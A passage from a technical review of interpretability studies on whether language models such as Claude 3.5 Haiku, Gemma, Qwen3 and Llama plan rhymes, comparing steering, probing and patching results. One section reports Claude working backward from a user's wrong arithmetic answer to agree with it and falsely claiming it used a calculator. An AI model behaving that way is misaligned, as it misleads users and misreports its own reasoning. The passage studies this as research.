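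With the added feature, Claude mostly ended the line with "green", although the word doesn't rhyme with "grab it". This is evidence against the possibility that the feature just makes "green" more likely everywhere and that the word tends to land at the end by chance. A few lines do have "green" in the middle, such as "debating whether it was green or red", but lines ending in "red" made up only 2% of the sample.

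### Which position holds the plan?

The researchers then repeated the intervention at different positions in the couplet, one at a time, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green". The probability of "green" as the last word rose only when they intervened at the newline.

This result counts against the idea that steering only raises a word's output score. If it did, steering should have worked best at the last position, as it did in the small open models that Jacopin steered. Steering may have had no effect at that position in Claude because of the kind of feature used. The "green" feature, which came from another poem, is active over the word "green" in many contexts. It represents the word rather than specifically signaling the model to write it, so other features have to turn it into an output.

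The sweep is weaker evidence that the plan could not have been anywhere else. Ameisen and colleagues normally keep the attention patterns from the unchanged run in their interventions. If the sweep followed that practice, a feature added at another position could affect the last word only to the extent that the model already attended to that position. The experiment would then show where Claude reads the plan from in this couplet, but not whether a plan elsewhere could have worked if the attention patterns had been allowed to change. The sweep also covers only one poem, as Jacopin points out.

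### Twenty-five poems

Lindsey and colleagues also tested a random sample of 25 poems, adding the "rabbit" or "green" feature. Claude ended its line with the matching word in 70% of cases. If each poem was tested once with each feature, that is 35 lines out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%.

In the published examples, Claude usually builds the line toward its final word. One poem begins "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", and Claude's own second line was "Stacked to the ceiling, a bibliophile's might". With "green" added, it wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green", and with "rabbit" added, it wrote "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit". Neither line rhymes with "delight". A model that was improvising could have picked a rhyme when it reached the end of the line, so the added word must have outweighed the rhyme by then.

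Other examples are less impressive. After a first line about a bot named Claude, the model described the bot as "helpful and green", which fits the word "green" in without really preparing for it. One line listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare". Either the scoring was lenient or the line was included by mistake. If the feature represents the animal more than the word, "hare" is a reasonable result, but rhyme depends on the particular word.

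The 70% measures how well Claude follows a plan that someone else has inserted, not how often it makes its own. The closest figure for how often it plans comes from a note to the study, where the researchers report finding features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may have no feature for the planned word in the other poems, or that Claude may not always plan.

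Separate evidence makes the first explanation plausible. The transcoder's estimates for Claude have an error of 21.7%, nearly twice the 11.5% for the 18-layer model, so it misses a good deal. Its features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature active in all of them, but found none. A search for planned words could fail in the same way if Claude uses different features for the same word in different kinds of poem.

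That doesn't rule out the second explanation. If the transcoder is missing plans, Claude may plan nearly every rhyme; otherwise, it may improvise half of them. Patching the entire newline state from one poem into another could reveal a plan that the features miss, because it doesn't rely on the transcoder. The poetry study doesn't report such a test.

### What outsiders can check

Jacopin notes that nobody outside Anthropic has checked the result from end to end, because Claude 3.5 Haiku and its transcoder are both proprietary. Other groups have looked for the same behaviour in open models, with mixed results, but failing to find it in those models wouldn't show that the finding about Claude was wrong.

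Jacopin also objects that the study states no steering strength, which is true of the position sweep and the 25 poems but not of the carrot couplet. The strengths given in the couplet's figures are large. To suppress a word, the researchers usually set its features to minus ten times their original value, which does much more than switch them off. The position sweep and the 25 poems are the two results that other researchers would most want to repeat. Without their steering strengths, it is hard to know how strongly the researchers had to steer to reach 70%, or whether stronger steering would have worked at other positions.

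The poem experiments include no comparison with random features, a control that Hanna and Ameisen later used in their experiments on grammatical articles. But changing random features would be unlikely to turn "rabbit" into "habit" 95% of the time, or to produce "chimpanzee" after a switch to an "-ee" rhyme. These results are persuasive evidence that the features do what their labels suggest. They are weaker evidence of how much the features affect the output at their normal strength.

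Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs and say that the selection is biased toward cases their tools can handle. The couplet is strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhyme in this case. It meets all three levels of the scale set out earlier, because the candidate words are readable at the newline, changing them changes the line's ending, and changing them also changes the words before the ending. We don't yet know how common this is in Claude's verse.

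### Working back from a suggested answer

The same study contains a second case of working backward, in arithmetic. A user asked for floor(5cos(23423)), where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude can't directly compute the cosine of such a large number, but it wrote that cos(23423) is about 0.8, that 5 times this is about 4, and that the user's answer was therefore right. The true cosine is about 0.755, which gives 3.78 and a correct answer of 3.

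In the graph for the digit "8" in "0.8", features for the user's 4 combine with features for dividing by 5, and the result, 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, promotes "8". Claude computed the cosine by working backward from the answer, the reverse of the order in its written steps.

Before any intervention, Claude gave "8" a 67% probability of being the next token. When the researchers suppressed any one of the five groups of features, that probability fell to 9% or less. In three of the five cases, the most likely digit became "4", at 80% to 97%, which is what Claude would write if it copied the user's number without dividing it.

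Changing the suggestion gave the clearest result:

| User's suggested answer | Cosine that Claude wrote | Five times that cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 |

The suggestion of 3 is especially informative because it was correct, yet Claude agreed with it by using a cosine of 0.6, which is far from the true value. With no suggestion, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and gave the cosine as −0.8939. The graph for that answer contains no sign of a real calculation, only what looks like a guess.

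For comparison, the researchers replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64, which Claude can work out. The graph then shows it computing the root of 64, and it correctly answered 4 whether the user suggested 1, 2 or 3. So Claude worked backward from the user's answer when it couldn't compute the cosine. The study can't explain why it used the user's answer in that case, since that depends on attention. Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge that the example is somewhat artificial and that they had a clear idea of what they would find.

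This case is weaker evidence of forward planning than the couplet. The target, the user's suggested answer of 4, was already in the prompt, so Claude didn't have to come up with it, and Nainani and colleagues' criterion would exclude the case as undecidable. The next step was also partly in the text, since Claude had already written that it would multiply by 5. But the backward step is unusually clear. The word "rabbit" only made certain phrases more suitable, whereas a target of 4 and a multiplication by 5 leave just one number that fits, and Claude wrote the fitting number for each of the four suggestions.

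## Do other models write a line toward its rhyme?

The evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhyme comes mainly from one couplet, in a model whose internals outsiders can't inspect. On Manifund, a site where donors fund research projects, master's student Jim Maar gave this as the reason for a follow-up study. The study used simple steering instead of a transcoder, which kept the computing cost to roughly $600 to $800.

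Maar and colleagues tested the 23 open models from their work on question answering, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and concluded that all of them plan their rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen studied couplets in Qwen-3 models and concluded that even the largest one they analysed, with 14 billion parameters, rarely plans several words ahead. The two studies disagree partly because they tested for backward planning in different ways.

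### Steering a couplet toward a new rhyme

A rhyme family is a set of words that rhyme, such as "king", "ring" and "wing". Maar and colleagues chose ten families and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each, 85 for computing steering vectors and 20 for testing. They then formed 20 pairs of a starting family and a target family.

The steering vector for a pair of families is 1.5 times the difference between their average hidden states, as in the earlier example of "sick" and "pain". Averaging cancels much of what is particular to each line, leaving what the lines in a family share. The researchers added the vector at a single token of a new first line and let the model write the second. They tried the last word of the first line and the newline after it, at every layer, and kept the combination that worked best. Steering at the last word worked in every model, usually in the lower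 layers. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect in only a few Gemma models.

For each test line, every model wrote 50 versions of the second line. Without steering, larger models rhymed more reliably than smaller ones, and models trained to follow instructions rhymed better than their base versions. With steering, most models ended the line in the target rhyme family about as often as they rhymed without steering. The clear exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed poorly even without steering.

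Ma and Rui repeated the experiment with ten rhyme families of their own and the same multiplier. Steering at the last word worked in all three of their models, including Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice the size of any model in the original study.

Jacopin had more mixed results with three small models. The same kind of steering cut Llama 3.2 3B's rhyme rate from 60% to 30%, but raised Gemma 2 2B's by 20 percentage points. Jacopin notes that the steering vector was about ten times as long in Gemma 2 2B as in Llama 3.2 3B, so a multiplier of 1.5 may steer one model much more strongly than another. This is a fair warning about comparing models, though a longer vector doesn't steer more strongly if the model's hidden states are longer too. Jacopin also steered at a fixed layer, four-fifths of the way up the model, whereas Maar and colleagues searched for the best layer.

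### Does the rest of the line call for the rhyme?

Steering would also change the last word of a model that improvised, so Maar and colleagues tested separately for backward planning. They used the regeneration test described earlier, in which a model finishes its second line again without seeing the first. Words from any rhyme family sometimes appear by chance, and the researchers estimate that rate from how often the other families appear.

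Without steering, the regenerated word belonged to the right rhyme family more often than chance in all 23 models. Lines that a model had written under steering led to the target family nearly as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

Steering also changed the predictions within the line. In one example, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B from "-ee" toward "-ight" and compared its predictions at each word with and without steering. After "Now", the first word of the line, the most probable next word changed from "it" to "all". The rest of the distribution barely changed at that point, and the larger differences came later in the line.

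Some of the regeneration score could come from subject matter rather than planning. Lines that end in "night" or "light" are often about darkness or stars, so a second line on the same subject may end in "bright" whether or not the model was working toward a rhyme. The steered lines partly control for this, because the first line keeps its original subject. But the steering vector may also include an average difference in subject between the two rhyme families.

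An improvising model can also keep adding words until one that rhymes happens to fit, then end the line there, so the finished line will suit its last word. A chance rate based on the other families doesn't correct for either effect.

### Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B

Steering can change a line well before its end, as it did in the line quoted earlier that Gemma 2 9B wrote after "a bird's wing". After "Soaring above", the ordinary version continues "where true joy will sing" and the steered version "bathed in a golden light", so their last five words differ.

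Maar and colleagues compared the model's scores for "where" and "bathed" at that point. Without steering, "bathed" scored 14.5 below "where". With steering, it scored 3.39 above. They then turned the steering off and replaced the outputs of just two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, with their outputs from the steered run. ("Head" is the name for one of the many units that carry out attention in each layer.) Now "bathed" scored 2.06 above "where", so the two heads accounted for most of the change:

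$$\frac{2.06-(-14.5)}{3.39-(-14.5)}\approx 93\%$$

In the other three couplets analysed, the same two heads accounted for 59%, 66% and 89%. In the 66% case, the change was too small to make the model prefer the steered continuation.

Throughout the second line, both heads attend only to the last word of the first line and the newline after it. They influence the next token only at certain positions, usually toward the end of the line. The MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then turn the information the heads carry over into particular words.

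This is good evidence of backward planning in these couplets, since "bathed" doesn't rhyme with anything relevant, yet the rhyme information still made it more likely. But the researchers picked positions where steering had a large effect, so the four examples don't show how often this happens.

### How Qwen-3 finds its rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics. Because the lines were new, the models were unlikely to recall a famous poem. Each Qwen-3 model then wrote a second line. The 14B model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting near-rhymes that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

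For each model, the researchers took up to 100 rhyming couplets and traced which transcoder features led to the last word. In one couplet, the first line was "Fury burns where calm once stayed" and the 14B model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The larger models show little sign of a plan when they start the second line. About halfway through it or later, features for being near the end of a line of verse become active. These direct attention to the end of the first line, where other features mark that a line has ended. Attention then brings over features for the sound "-ayed", which raise the score of "laid".

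Because the diagrams hold attention fixed, they can't show what directs it, so Hanna and Ameisen tested this step in the models themselves:

- They multiplied the near-the-end features by five early in the second line. All but the smallest model then rhymed more than two words too soon, and sometimes kept on rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".
- They reversed the same features, multiplying them by minus five. The larger models now rhymed less than 20% of the time, on couplets where they had always rhymed before.
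- They reversed the features that mark the end of the first line, and rhyming fell just as far.
- They redirected five attention heads away from the end of the first line. This did less damage but still reduced rhyming a great deal.

A model that retrieves the rhyme sound this late has only a few words left in which to set up the rhyme. This is much closer to improvisation than to Claude's planning of "rabbit".

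Hanna and Ameisen then steered the models toward a new rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for the original sound by minus three and added the features for another couplet's sound at seven times their usual strength. The 8B and 14B models ended on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and their rhyming rate without steering was not much higher. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, by more than random sampling would explain.

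### Swapping the lines

Steering could change the words in a line without making them fit the new rhyme better. To test whether the fit improved, Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, and had the model finish each. If steering had led the model to prepare for the new rhyme, the model should produce that rhyme more easily from the steered line.

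| Unfinished second line | Steering while finishing it | Rhyme counted | How often the model produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | On | New | About 40% in the larger models |
| Original | On | New | About the same |
| Original | Off | Original | Nearly 100% |
| Steered | Off | Original | Nearly 60% |

With steering on, the model was about as likely to reach the new rhyme from a line it had written for the old rhyme as from one it had written for the new rhyme, so the words leading up to the rhyme seem to have contributed nothing.

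With steering off, the original rhyme was much more common after the original line than after a steered one, but this doesn't show that the original line suited the rhyme. The researchers had kept only couplets that rhymed, and the model always picked its most probable word, so giving it the same unfinished line again nearly always produced the same rhyming ending. For the 14B model, the 60% after a steered line is its usual rhyme rate.

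The 8B and 14B models did slightly better than the smaller ones with the steered line, which may be the start of backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models first learn to plan in the tasks that reduce training loss most. Ordinary text often requires a choice between "a" and "an" but rarely contains couplets.

### Why do the two tests disagree?

Both tests remove the last word, but they leave the model with different information. In the regeneration test, only the unfinished line can point the model to the rhyme, so even a slight lean toward one rhyme family will stand out against a low chance rate. In the swap test, the first line and the steering already push the model toward the new rhyme, so the test measures how much a suitable line adds. A line that slightly favors its rhyme could therefore make little difference there.

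This explanation has limits, because the larger models reached the new rhyme only 40% of the time, which left plenty of room for a well-prepared line to raise that rate. The choice of models can't explain the disagreement either, because Maar and colleagues included Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

The swap test may have missed a real effect. More than half of the steered lines failed to reach the new rhyme, so there is no reason to expect them to suit it. The rule for finding rhyme features also misses many, partly because Qwen-3 represents a sound like "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. Maar and colleagues used a vector that averages whole hidden states, so their method doesn't depend on finding the right features.

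However, shared subjects and convenient stopping points could have raised the regeneration scores. Neither study ran both tests on the same lines. Doing so would help show how much each of these problems matters.

The studies agree more about timing. The two heads in Gemma 2 9B act mostly near the end of the line, and Qwen-3 also retrieves its rhyme there. This suggests that when open models of this size prepare for a rhyme, they usually prepare the final phrase rather than the whole line.

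### Planning a phrase

Hanna and Ameisen found more direct signs of this in a small minority of the 14B model's couplets. In these, a feature that promotes a particular word, which they call a "say X" feature, was active before the model reached that word. For example, the feature for "night" was already active when the model wrote "in the".

To see what such features do in ordinary prose, the researchers gave the models short fragments from TinyStories, a collection of children's stories, and multiplied the features for one word by three, five or seven. They then checked whether the word appeared, whether the text was coherent up to that point, and whether the words before it had changed to suit it.

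In one story, a girl "saw a cat and started to follow it", but with the "night" feature boosted, she "saw a cat in the night". Boosting the "dream" feature often led to phrases such as "recurring dream" or "American dream". Larger models more often produced the boosted word and adapted the words before it.

But even the 14B model met all three conditions only about 10% of the time. Strong steering often put the word where it didn't belong. The successes also look a lot like stock phrases. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the models may plan for a word by making common phrases that end in it more likely. That would still be backward planning by their definition, since the feature for "night" leads to "in the", but it requires much less than composing a line around its ending.

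### Planning and improvisation in Gemma 2 2B

When Nainani and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B with the carrot couplet, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and they found no feature that met their criteria for planning.

They then examined the roughly 26,000 features that explained most of the model's choice of "habit". One group responds to sounds such as "et" and another to compulsion, in phrases such as "had to grab", and "habit" suits both. The features that promote the word affected the output only at the last position, so the researchers think the model combined sound and meaning there.

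That conclusion rests on one couplet and on a criterion that could miss the most likely kind of plan, which is to end the line on a certain sound. A feature meets the criterion only if it promotes the later word itself. But the rhyme features in Qwen-3 represent sounds rather than whole words, and steering in Maar and colleagues' study mostly moved models between rhyme families.

The same researchers also studied 60 short Python problems that the instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 2B could solve. By their criteria, the model planned in 13 and improvised in 11. The other 36 were inconclusive.

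In one of the clearer cases, the model had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. Its solution began with `digits.sort()`, which sorts the list. A feature that promotes "sort" was active just before the model wrote "digits". When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model began with "max_num =" instead and never sorted the list. The model seems to have written "digits" because it was about to sort the list, much as it might write "an" because "accountant" is coming.

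Another case, in which the task was to find the $n$th tetrahedral number, is much less convincing. The correct formula, $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$, contains a 2, and the researchers trace the plan for this "2" back to a feature at the word "find" in the prompt. But "find" comes before the prompt mentions tetrahedral numbers, and attention at each token covers only that token and earlier ones, so the feature can't be a plan for this formula. Suppressing it still changed the answer, which illustrates how researchers using a criterion of this kind can mistake general disruption for planning.

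The base version of the model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time, although the planning problems may have been harder. On the tetrahedral problem, the base model had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and wrote a wrong formula containing the minus sign. Suppressing the minus-sign feature led it to write the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction training improves a model's choice between possible plans rather than creating the ability to plan.

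### Is it a plan or a memory of the first line?

The effect of steering at the end of the first line has another possible explanation. Even a model that improvises needs information about the sound it must rhyme with, and it can get this from the hidden state at "wing". If steering makes this state resemble the state at "light", the model may continue as if the first line had ended in "light" and choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the next line. Steering would then have changed the model's representation of the prompt rather than a plan.

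Maar and colleagues argue that changing an early position couldn't predictably change a later word unless that position represented the word. Editing the prompt is a counterexample, because replacing "wing" with "light" in the text will predictably change the rhyme even in a model that never plans.

An experiment by Ma and Rui comes very close to such an edit. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear", and replaced the hidden states at that word, at every layer, with those from the other prompt. Later positions get information about the word only through these states, so the swap has the same effect on everything that follows as changing the word itself.

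After the swap, Gemma-3-27B rhymed with the new word 85% of the time and Qwen3-32B 76% of the time. These figures measure how well the models rhyme, whether or not they plan. Ma and Rui conclude that every model they tested except Gemma-3-27B keeps relying on the rhyme word throughout the second line.

The objection applies equally to Hanna and Ameisen's steering. They count the features for "-ayed" at the end of the first line as forward planning, because these features determine the coming rhyme. But a model that improvised its rhyme would also need these features after reading "stayed". In a couplet, the sound the model has just read is also the sound it has to produce, so the same features can represent both. They are a plan only if the model uses them to choose words before the end of the second line. Changing the rhyme by steering is therefore weak evidence of planning by itself, and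 the case for planning depends on evidence of backward planning.

Maar and colleagues did rule out a simpler version of the objection, that steering might just replace one token with another because the words in a rhyme family usually share their last token. Between 51% and 72% of the rhyming words are single tokens, depending on the model family, and the results were much the same when the researchers kept only test lines ending in such words. The vector must therefore carry something more general than a token, though it could still be a sound.

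A feature in Gemma 2 9B is harder to explain as a simple record of the last word. It responds to words that rhyme with "night". In a couplet with that rhyme, it is active at the last word of the first line and at the newline that follows. It is not active at the newline after the second line, when the model has no further rhyme to find. A record of the last word should be active at both newlines, since both lines end in a rhyming word. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't stand out at newlines.

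The best way to avoid the objection is to steer between two words that both rhyme with the first line, because the record of the rhyme sound can then stay the same. Maar and colleagues tried this with the line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight", steering toward either "night" or "light" at the newline. Steering changed the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B.

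Some of that effect may again come from subject matter. The researchers computed the vectors from first lines that strongly suggested one of the two words, and any association with darkness will favour "night". Even so, the effect was smaller than that of steering between rhyme families. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for a particular word, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit", may emerge only in larger models.

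## Where is the rhyme held while the line is being written?

If the first line of a couplet ends in "fright", a model has to end the second line on a word with the same sound, perhaps "night". It could get the sound by attending to "fright" when it needs the rhyme, in which case it may have no plan at all. Qwen-3 models seem to work this way, since Hanna and Ameisen found that they retrieve the rhyme about halfway through the second line or later. Alternatively, a model could prepare for the rhyme at the newline token, before it writes any of the second line.

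The newline is informative because it has no sound of its own. If its state contains information about the rhyme sound, that information must have come from earlier tokens through attention, whereas the state at "fright" would represent that word whether or not the model was planning. If changing the newline's state changes the rhyme several words later, the model used information it had computed before it started the line.

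A model that holds the rhyme at the newline may not yet have chosen a word. It could copy the sound "-ight" there and pick "night" only when it reaches the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues found candidate words at the newline in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is stronger evidence of planning than a sound alone.

### Can a probe find the rhyme at the newline?

Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines, and had open models write their own. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on the other 200. Each probe was trained to predict the rhyme word of the model's own second line from the hidden state at one position and layer.

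In Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, the probes did much better at the last word of the first line and at the newline than at the words that followed. General predictability can't explain this result, because a probe on the first word of the second line did worse than one on the newline, despite being one token closer to the rhyme.

To compare models of different sizes, Ma and Rui measured how much higher accuracy was at the newline than at the first word of the second line, using the layer where this difference was largest. In Gemma-3, the difference grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was indistinguishable from zero in models with up to 8 billion parameters but clear in the largest model of each family. Choosing the layer with the largest difference inflates the figure somewhat, so the smaller differences are somewhat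 less reliable.

So in larger models, information about the rhyme collects at the newline, though later positions may never use it.

### What happens when the newline's state changes?

To find out whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui patched hidden states between their five pairs of prompts, which differ only in the last word of the first line. The two words in each pair were close in meaning: "fright" and "fear", "grief" and "pain", "bliss" and "joy", "dark" and "night", "doom" and "dread". Swapping the words therefore changed the rhyme but kept the subject almost the same. Each prompt also included the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". They patched the state at one position after one layer, then had the model finish the line 20 times for each pair.

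In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, swapping the state at the last word in early layers changed the rhyme, but this stopped working around layer 30. Swapping the state at the newline started to work at about the same depth. Its effect peaked at layer 33, where 63% of lines ended on the other prompt's rhyme (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%).

Ma and Rui call this a handoff. Below layer 30, the newline doesn't yet contain the rhyme in a form the model uses, so a swap at the newline has no effect. Around layer 30, attention copies the rhyme from the last word to the newline. Above that, later positions get the rhyme mainly from the newline, so changing the last word no longer has much effect.

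None of the other 13 models tested showed a handoff. Swapping the newline's state at every layer at once switched 67% of Gemma-3-27B's lines to the other rhyme. The rates in the other models were between 0% and 7%, including 1% in Qwen3-32B and 2% in Llama-3.1-70B, even though a probe can read the rhyme at the newline in both.

The 7% rates probably reflect chance rhymes. One comes from Qwen3-0.6B, where even a swap at the last word produced the other rhyme only 1% of the time. That model hardly responds to the rhyme word, so the test provides little evidence about where it would store a plan.

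There were only five pairs of prompts, and in Gemma-3-27B the rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across them. The steering results are somewhat reassuring because they cover ten rhyme families and 1,000 first lines. Steering at the newline in layers 30 to 40 switched Gemma-3-27B to the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines. It had no measurable effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

Maar and colleagues blocked attention in Gemma 3 27B to the last word of the first line, to the newline, or to both. The model still rhymed well when either one was blocked, but not when both were. So even after the handoff, the model can evidently get the rhyme from the last word if the newline is unavailable. When the two positions indicate different rhymes, as they do after a swap at the newline, it usually follows the newline.

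The blocking experiment also links the newline to the words before the rhyme. Maar and colleagues used a regeneration test, which checks whether an unfinished line leads toward its rhyme without the first line in view. Scores were highest when the model could attend to both positions. Steering at the newline in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B also gave regeneration scores comparable to those from steering at the last word. In these two models, a change at the newline seems to affect the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

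### How does the rhyme reach the newline?

Ma and Rui also looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the newline in Gemma-3-27B. Replacing the output of one head at a time at the newline, in layers 27 to 45, had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly each attends from the newline to the last word. Three heads, in layers 28 and 30, give that word at least 95% of their attention.

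Replacing the outputs of those three heads together still did almost nothing, but replacing those of the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of lines. This jump would make sense if several heads bring in copies of the same information, because the line would keep its original rhyme as long as enough heads still supplied it.

The 46% could include information that the heads picked up from elsewhere in the other prompt, so Ma and Rui isolated the path from the last word:

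- They ran the original prompt with only the last word's state replaced, and recorded what each head then produced at the newline.
- They ran the original prompt unchanged, and inserted the recorded outputs of the five heads at the newline.

Intervening on the five heads moved the rhyme in 57% of lines. Swapping the whole newline state at the best layer moved it in 63%, so the five heads recovered about 90% of that effect. Intervening on randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did replacing MLP outputs at the newline.

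The 90% figure is probably a little too high. The rate varied between 44% and 57% with five to nine heads, and five heads happened to give the highest rate. The lowest rate would mean that the heads recover about 70%. Ma and Rui used only five prompt pairs, so they can't say whether other rhymes use the same heads.

### Testing the Claude result in small models

Jacopin asked whether the result from Claude 3.5 Haiku extends to much smaller models: Gemma 2 2B, which has 2.6 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 1B, and Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. The September 2026 study splits that result into three claims:

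- Steering toward a new rhyme works at only one position.
- That position is the newline before the line, not the token just before the rhyme word.
- Features for the planned word are active at the newline.

An improvising model could satisfy the claim about a single position without satisfying the other two, which are the evidence for planning.

Jacopin tested seven combinations of a model, an open cross-layer transcoder and a rhyme. The prompts were four-line poems without their last word, because these models rarely rhyme without a few lines to imitate. One ends "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and added a feature for "around", at each position in turn.

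The results supported the claim about a single position. In six of the seven combinations, the effective position was the final token of the prompt, and in the seventh it was the token before that. Of 444 further cases analyzed, 247 showed a detectable effect, which always peaked at the final token. But only two of the seven combinations raised the new word's probability enough to change what the model wrote, to 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama.

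Steering at a newline had no effect on the rhyme word at any of eight strengths. Jacopin also examined every feature active at the newlines and counted those that promote words with the right rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, these made up 0.00% of active features at the newlines, compared with 0.28% in mid-line. For three of the Qwen3 combinations, the share was slightly higher at the newline (0.76% against 0.69%, for example), although Jacopin states that it never was. With one prompt per combination, differences this small are not evidence of a plan.

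### Adding "around" before the line begins

These prompts leave the model only one word to write, so it has little to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the poems off at the newline after the third line, steered the models at that newline, and had them write the whole fourth line.

In Gemma 2 2B, steering had a strong but brief effect. The added word "around" opened the line in 703 of 720 samples, and in none without steering. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends on the original rhyme with "about". In Llama 3.2 1B, the added word opened 470 of 540 lines.

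With steering, only 38 of Gemma's 720 lines ended in the new rhyme family, compared with 21 of 720 without it. Excluding the lines that ended on "around" itself leaves 23 with steering and 17 without, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Jacopin also reports stricter counts, which exclude lines that contain "around" earlier on, and concludes from them that steering removes rhymes the model would have produced by itself. The counts can't support this conclusion, because 703 of the 720 steered lines contain "around". The rule discards nearly all of them, and we would expect almost no examples of the new rhyme in the few that remain.

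Jacopin's experiment does rule out a large effect. It would have detected a change in as few as 1.3% to 6.1% of lines, depending on the model and transcoder. In Claude, by comparison, adding a planned word made the line end on that word in 70% of poems.

However, Jacopin searched for features that directly promote a given word, so it is unsurprising that adding one makes the model write that word immediately. A small model could have a plan made of more general features, like the one for "green" in Claude, and this method could fail to detect or affect it.

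### Swapping the whole state in Gemma 2 2B

Activation patching avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on finding the right features. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems whose first three lines were identical except for the last word of the third, which set a different rhyme in each poem. Before Gemma 2 2B wrote the fourth line of one poem, Jacopin replaced the model's entire state at the newline, at every layer, with its state from the other poem.

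With the swap, the line ended on the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 of 1,260 without it. A difference that small would often arise by chance. Swapping one layer at a time gave much the same result. Gemma's lines ended on the original rhyme about as often with the swap (384 lines) as without it (357).

Those 357 lines also set a limit on what the swap could have achieved, because Gemma rhymed in only 28% of lines to begin with. If the newline had fully controlled the rhyme, the swap should still have redirected several hundred lines, but it redirected about a dozen.

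The newline states in a pair differed, so they contained some information about the word that ended the third line. Gemma 2 2B didn't use that information to choose its rhyme, but the swap had a small effect on the opening of the next line, which began with the other poem's word 33 times instead of 4.

The reported controls don't include a swap at the rhyme word, which would show how easily this setup can change a rhyme. Ma and Rui partly fill that gap with results from Gemma-3-4B, where swapping the last word's state changed the rhyme in 78% of lines and swapping the newline's state never did.

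Jacopin notes that the patching result covers only one model, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on these poems for the test to work. The design also can't detect an effect that occurs in less than about 1.4% of lines, and the study doesn't bear on Claude. Jacopin describes the planning claims as "not recovered" in these models rather than refuted, and treats improvisation as the simplest explanation but not as a finding.

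### The earlier report of a replication

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, April 2026) reported that the Claude result replicated in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The September study reinterprets this work, which used the same poem about the hidden passage. Steering at the final position raised the probability of "around" from about $5\times10^{-8}$ to 0.457, and steering at any other position had no effect.

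The paper called that final position the planning site. It was the effective position in this experiment, and it came after "And found a hidden passage", when the rhyme was the next word. Both this graph and Claude's show a single spike, but only Claude's suggests a plan, because the effective position in Claude came before any of the line was written.

A revised version from July 2026 corrects this. According to its opening note, the replication holds for the single spike but not for its location, and the position is now called the "commitment site". The note also reports that an exploratory analysis read the transcoder's features from the wrong point in each layer. That analysis showed three rhyme features active at the final token, with values of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36, but Jacopin explains in the September study that all three are zero when read correctly. "Suppressing" them therefore removed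 nothing from the model's state and only added a push away from the old rhyme words.

The paper uses "prolepsis" to describe a pattern in which a model settles on an answer in its early layers, attention heads carry the answer to the output, and no later layer reverses it. "Early" refers to layers within a single forward pass, not to positions in the text, so a model could show this pattern even if it chose each word only when generating it. Jacopin reports the same pattern when Llama 3.2 1B recalls facts.

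The revision also weakens two of the paper's broader claims:

- **Transcoders:** The original version held that only transcoder features can reveal planning. The revision limits this to a comparison with six other methods. Even that comparison was uneven, because the paper counted the other methods as successful only if the target became the most probable word, while it judged the transcoder by any rise in probability.
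- **Depth:** The original version held that a model needs more than 16 layers to keep to a rhyme. The revision calls this a hypothesis drawn from two models. Part of the evidence is that Gemma produced no rhymes in ten couplets when it skipped layers 22 to 25, but it had produced only two in ten with every layer in place.

### Why do the models differ?

The table summarizes the newline results. For Gemma-3, Qwen3 and Llama-3, "readable" means that a probe does better at the newline than at the first word of the next line. The percentages are the share of lines that took on the other rhyme after researchers swapped the newline's state at every layer.

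| Model | Parameters | Method | Is the rhyme readable at the newline? | Does changing the newline change the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not public | Transcoder features | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma-3 | 27B | Probes, patching, steering | Yes | Yes, 67% |
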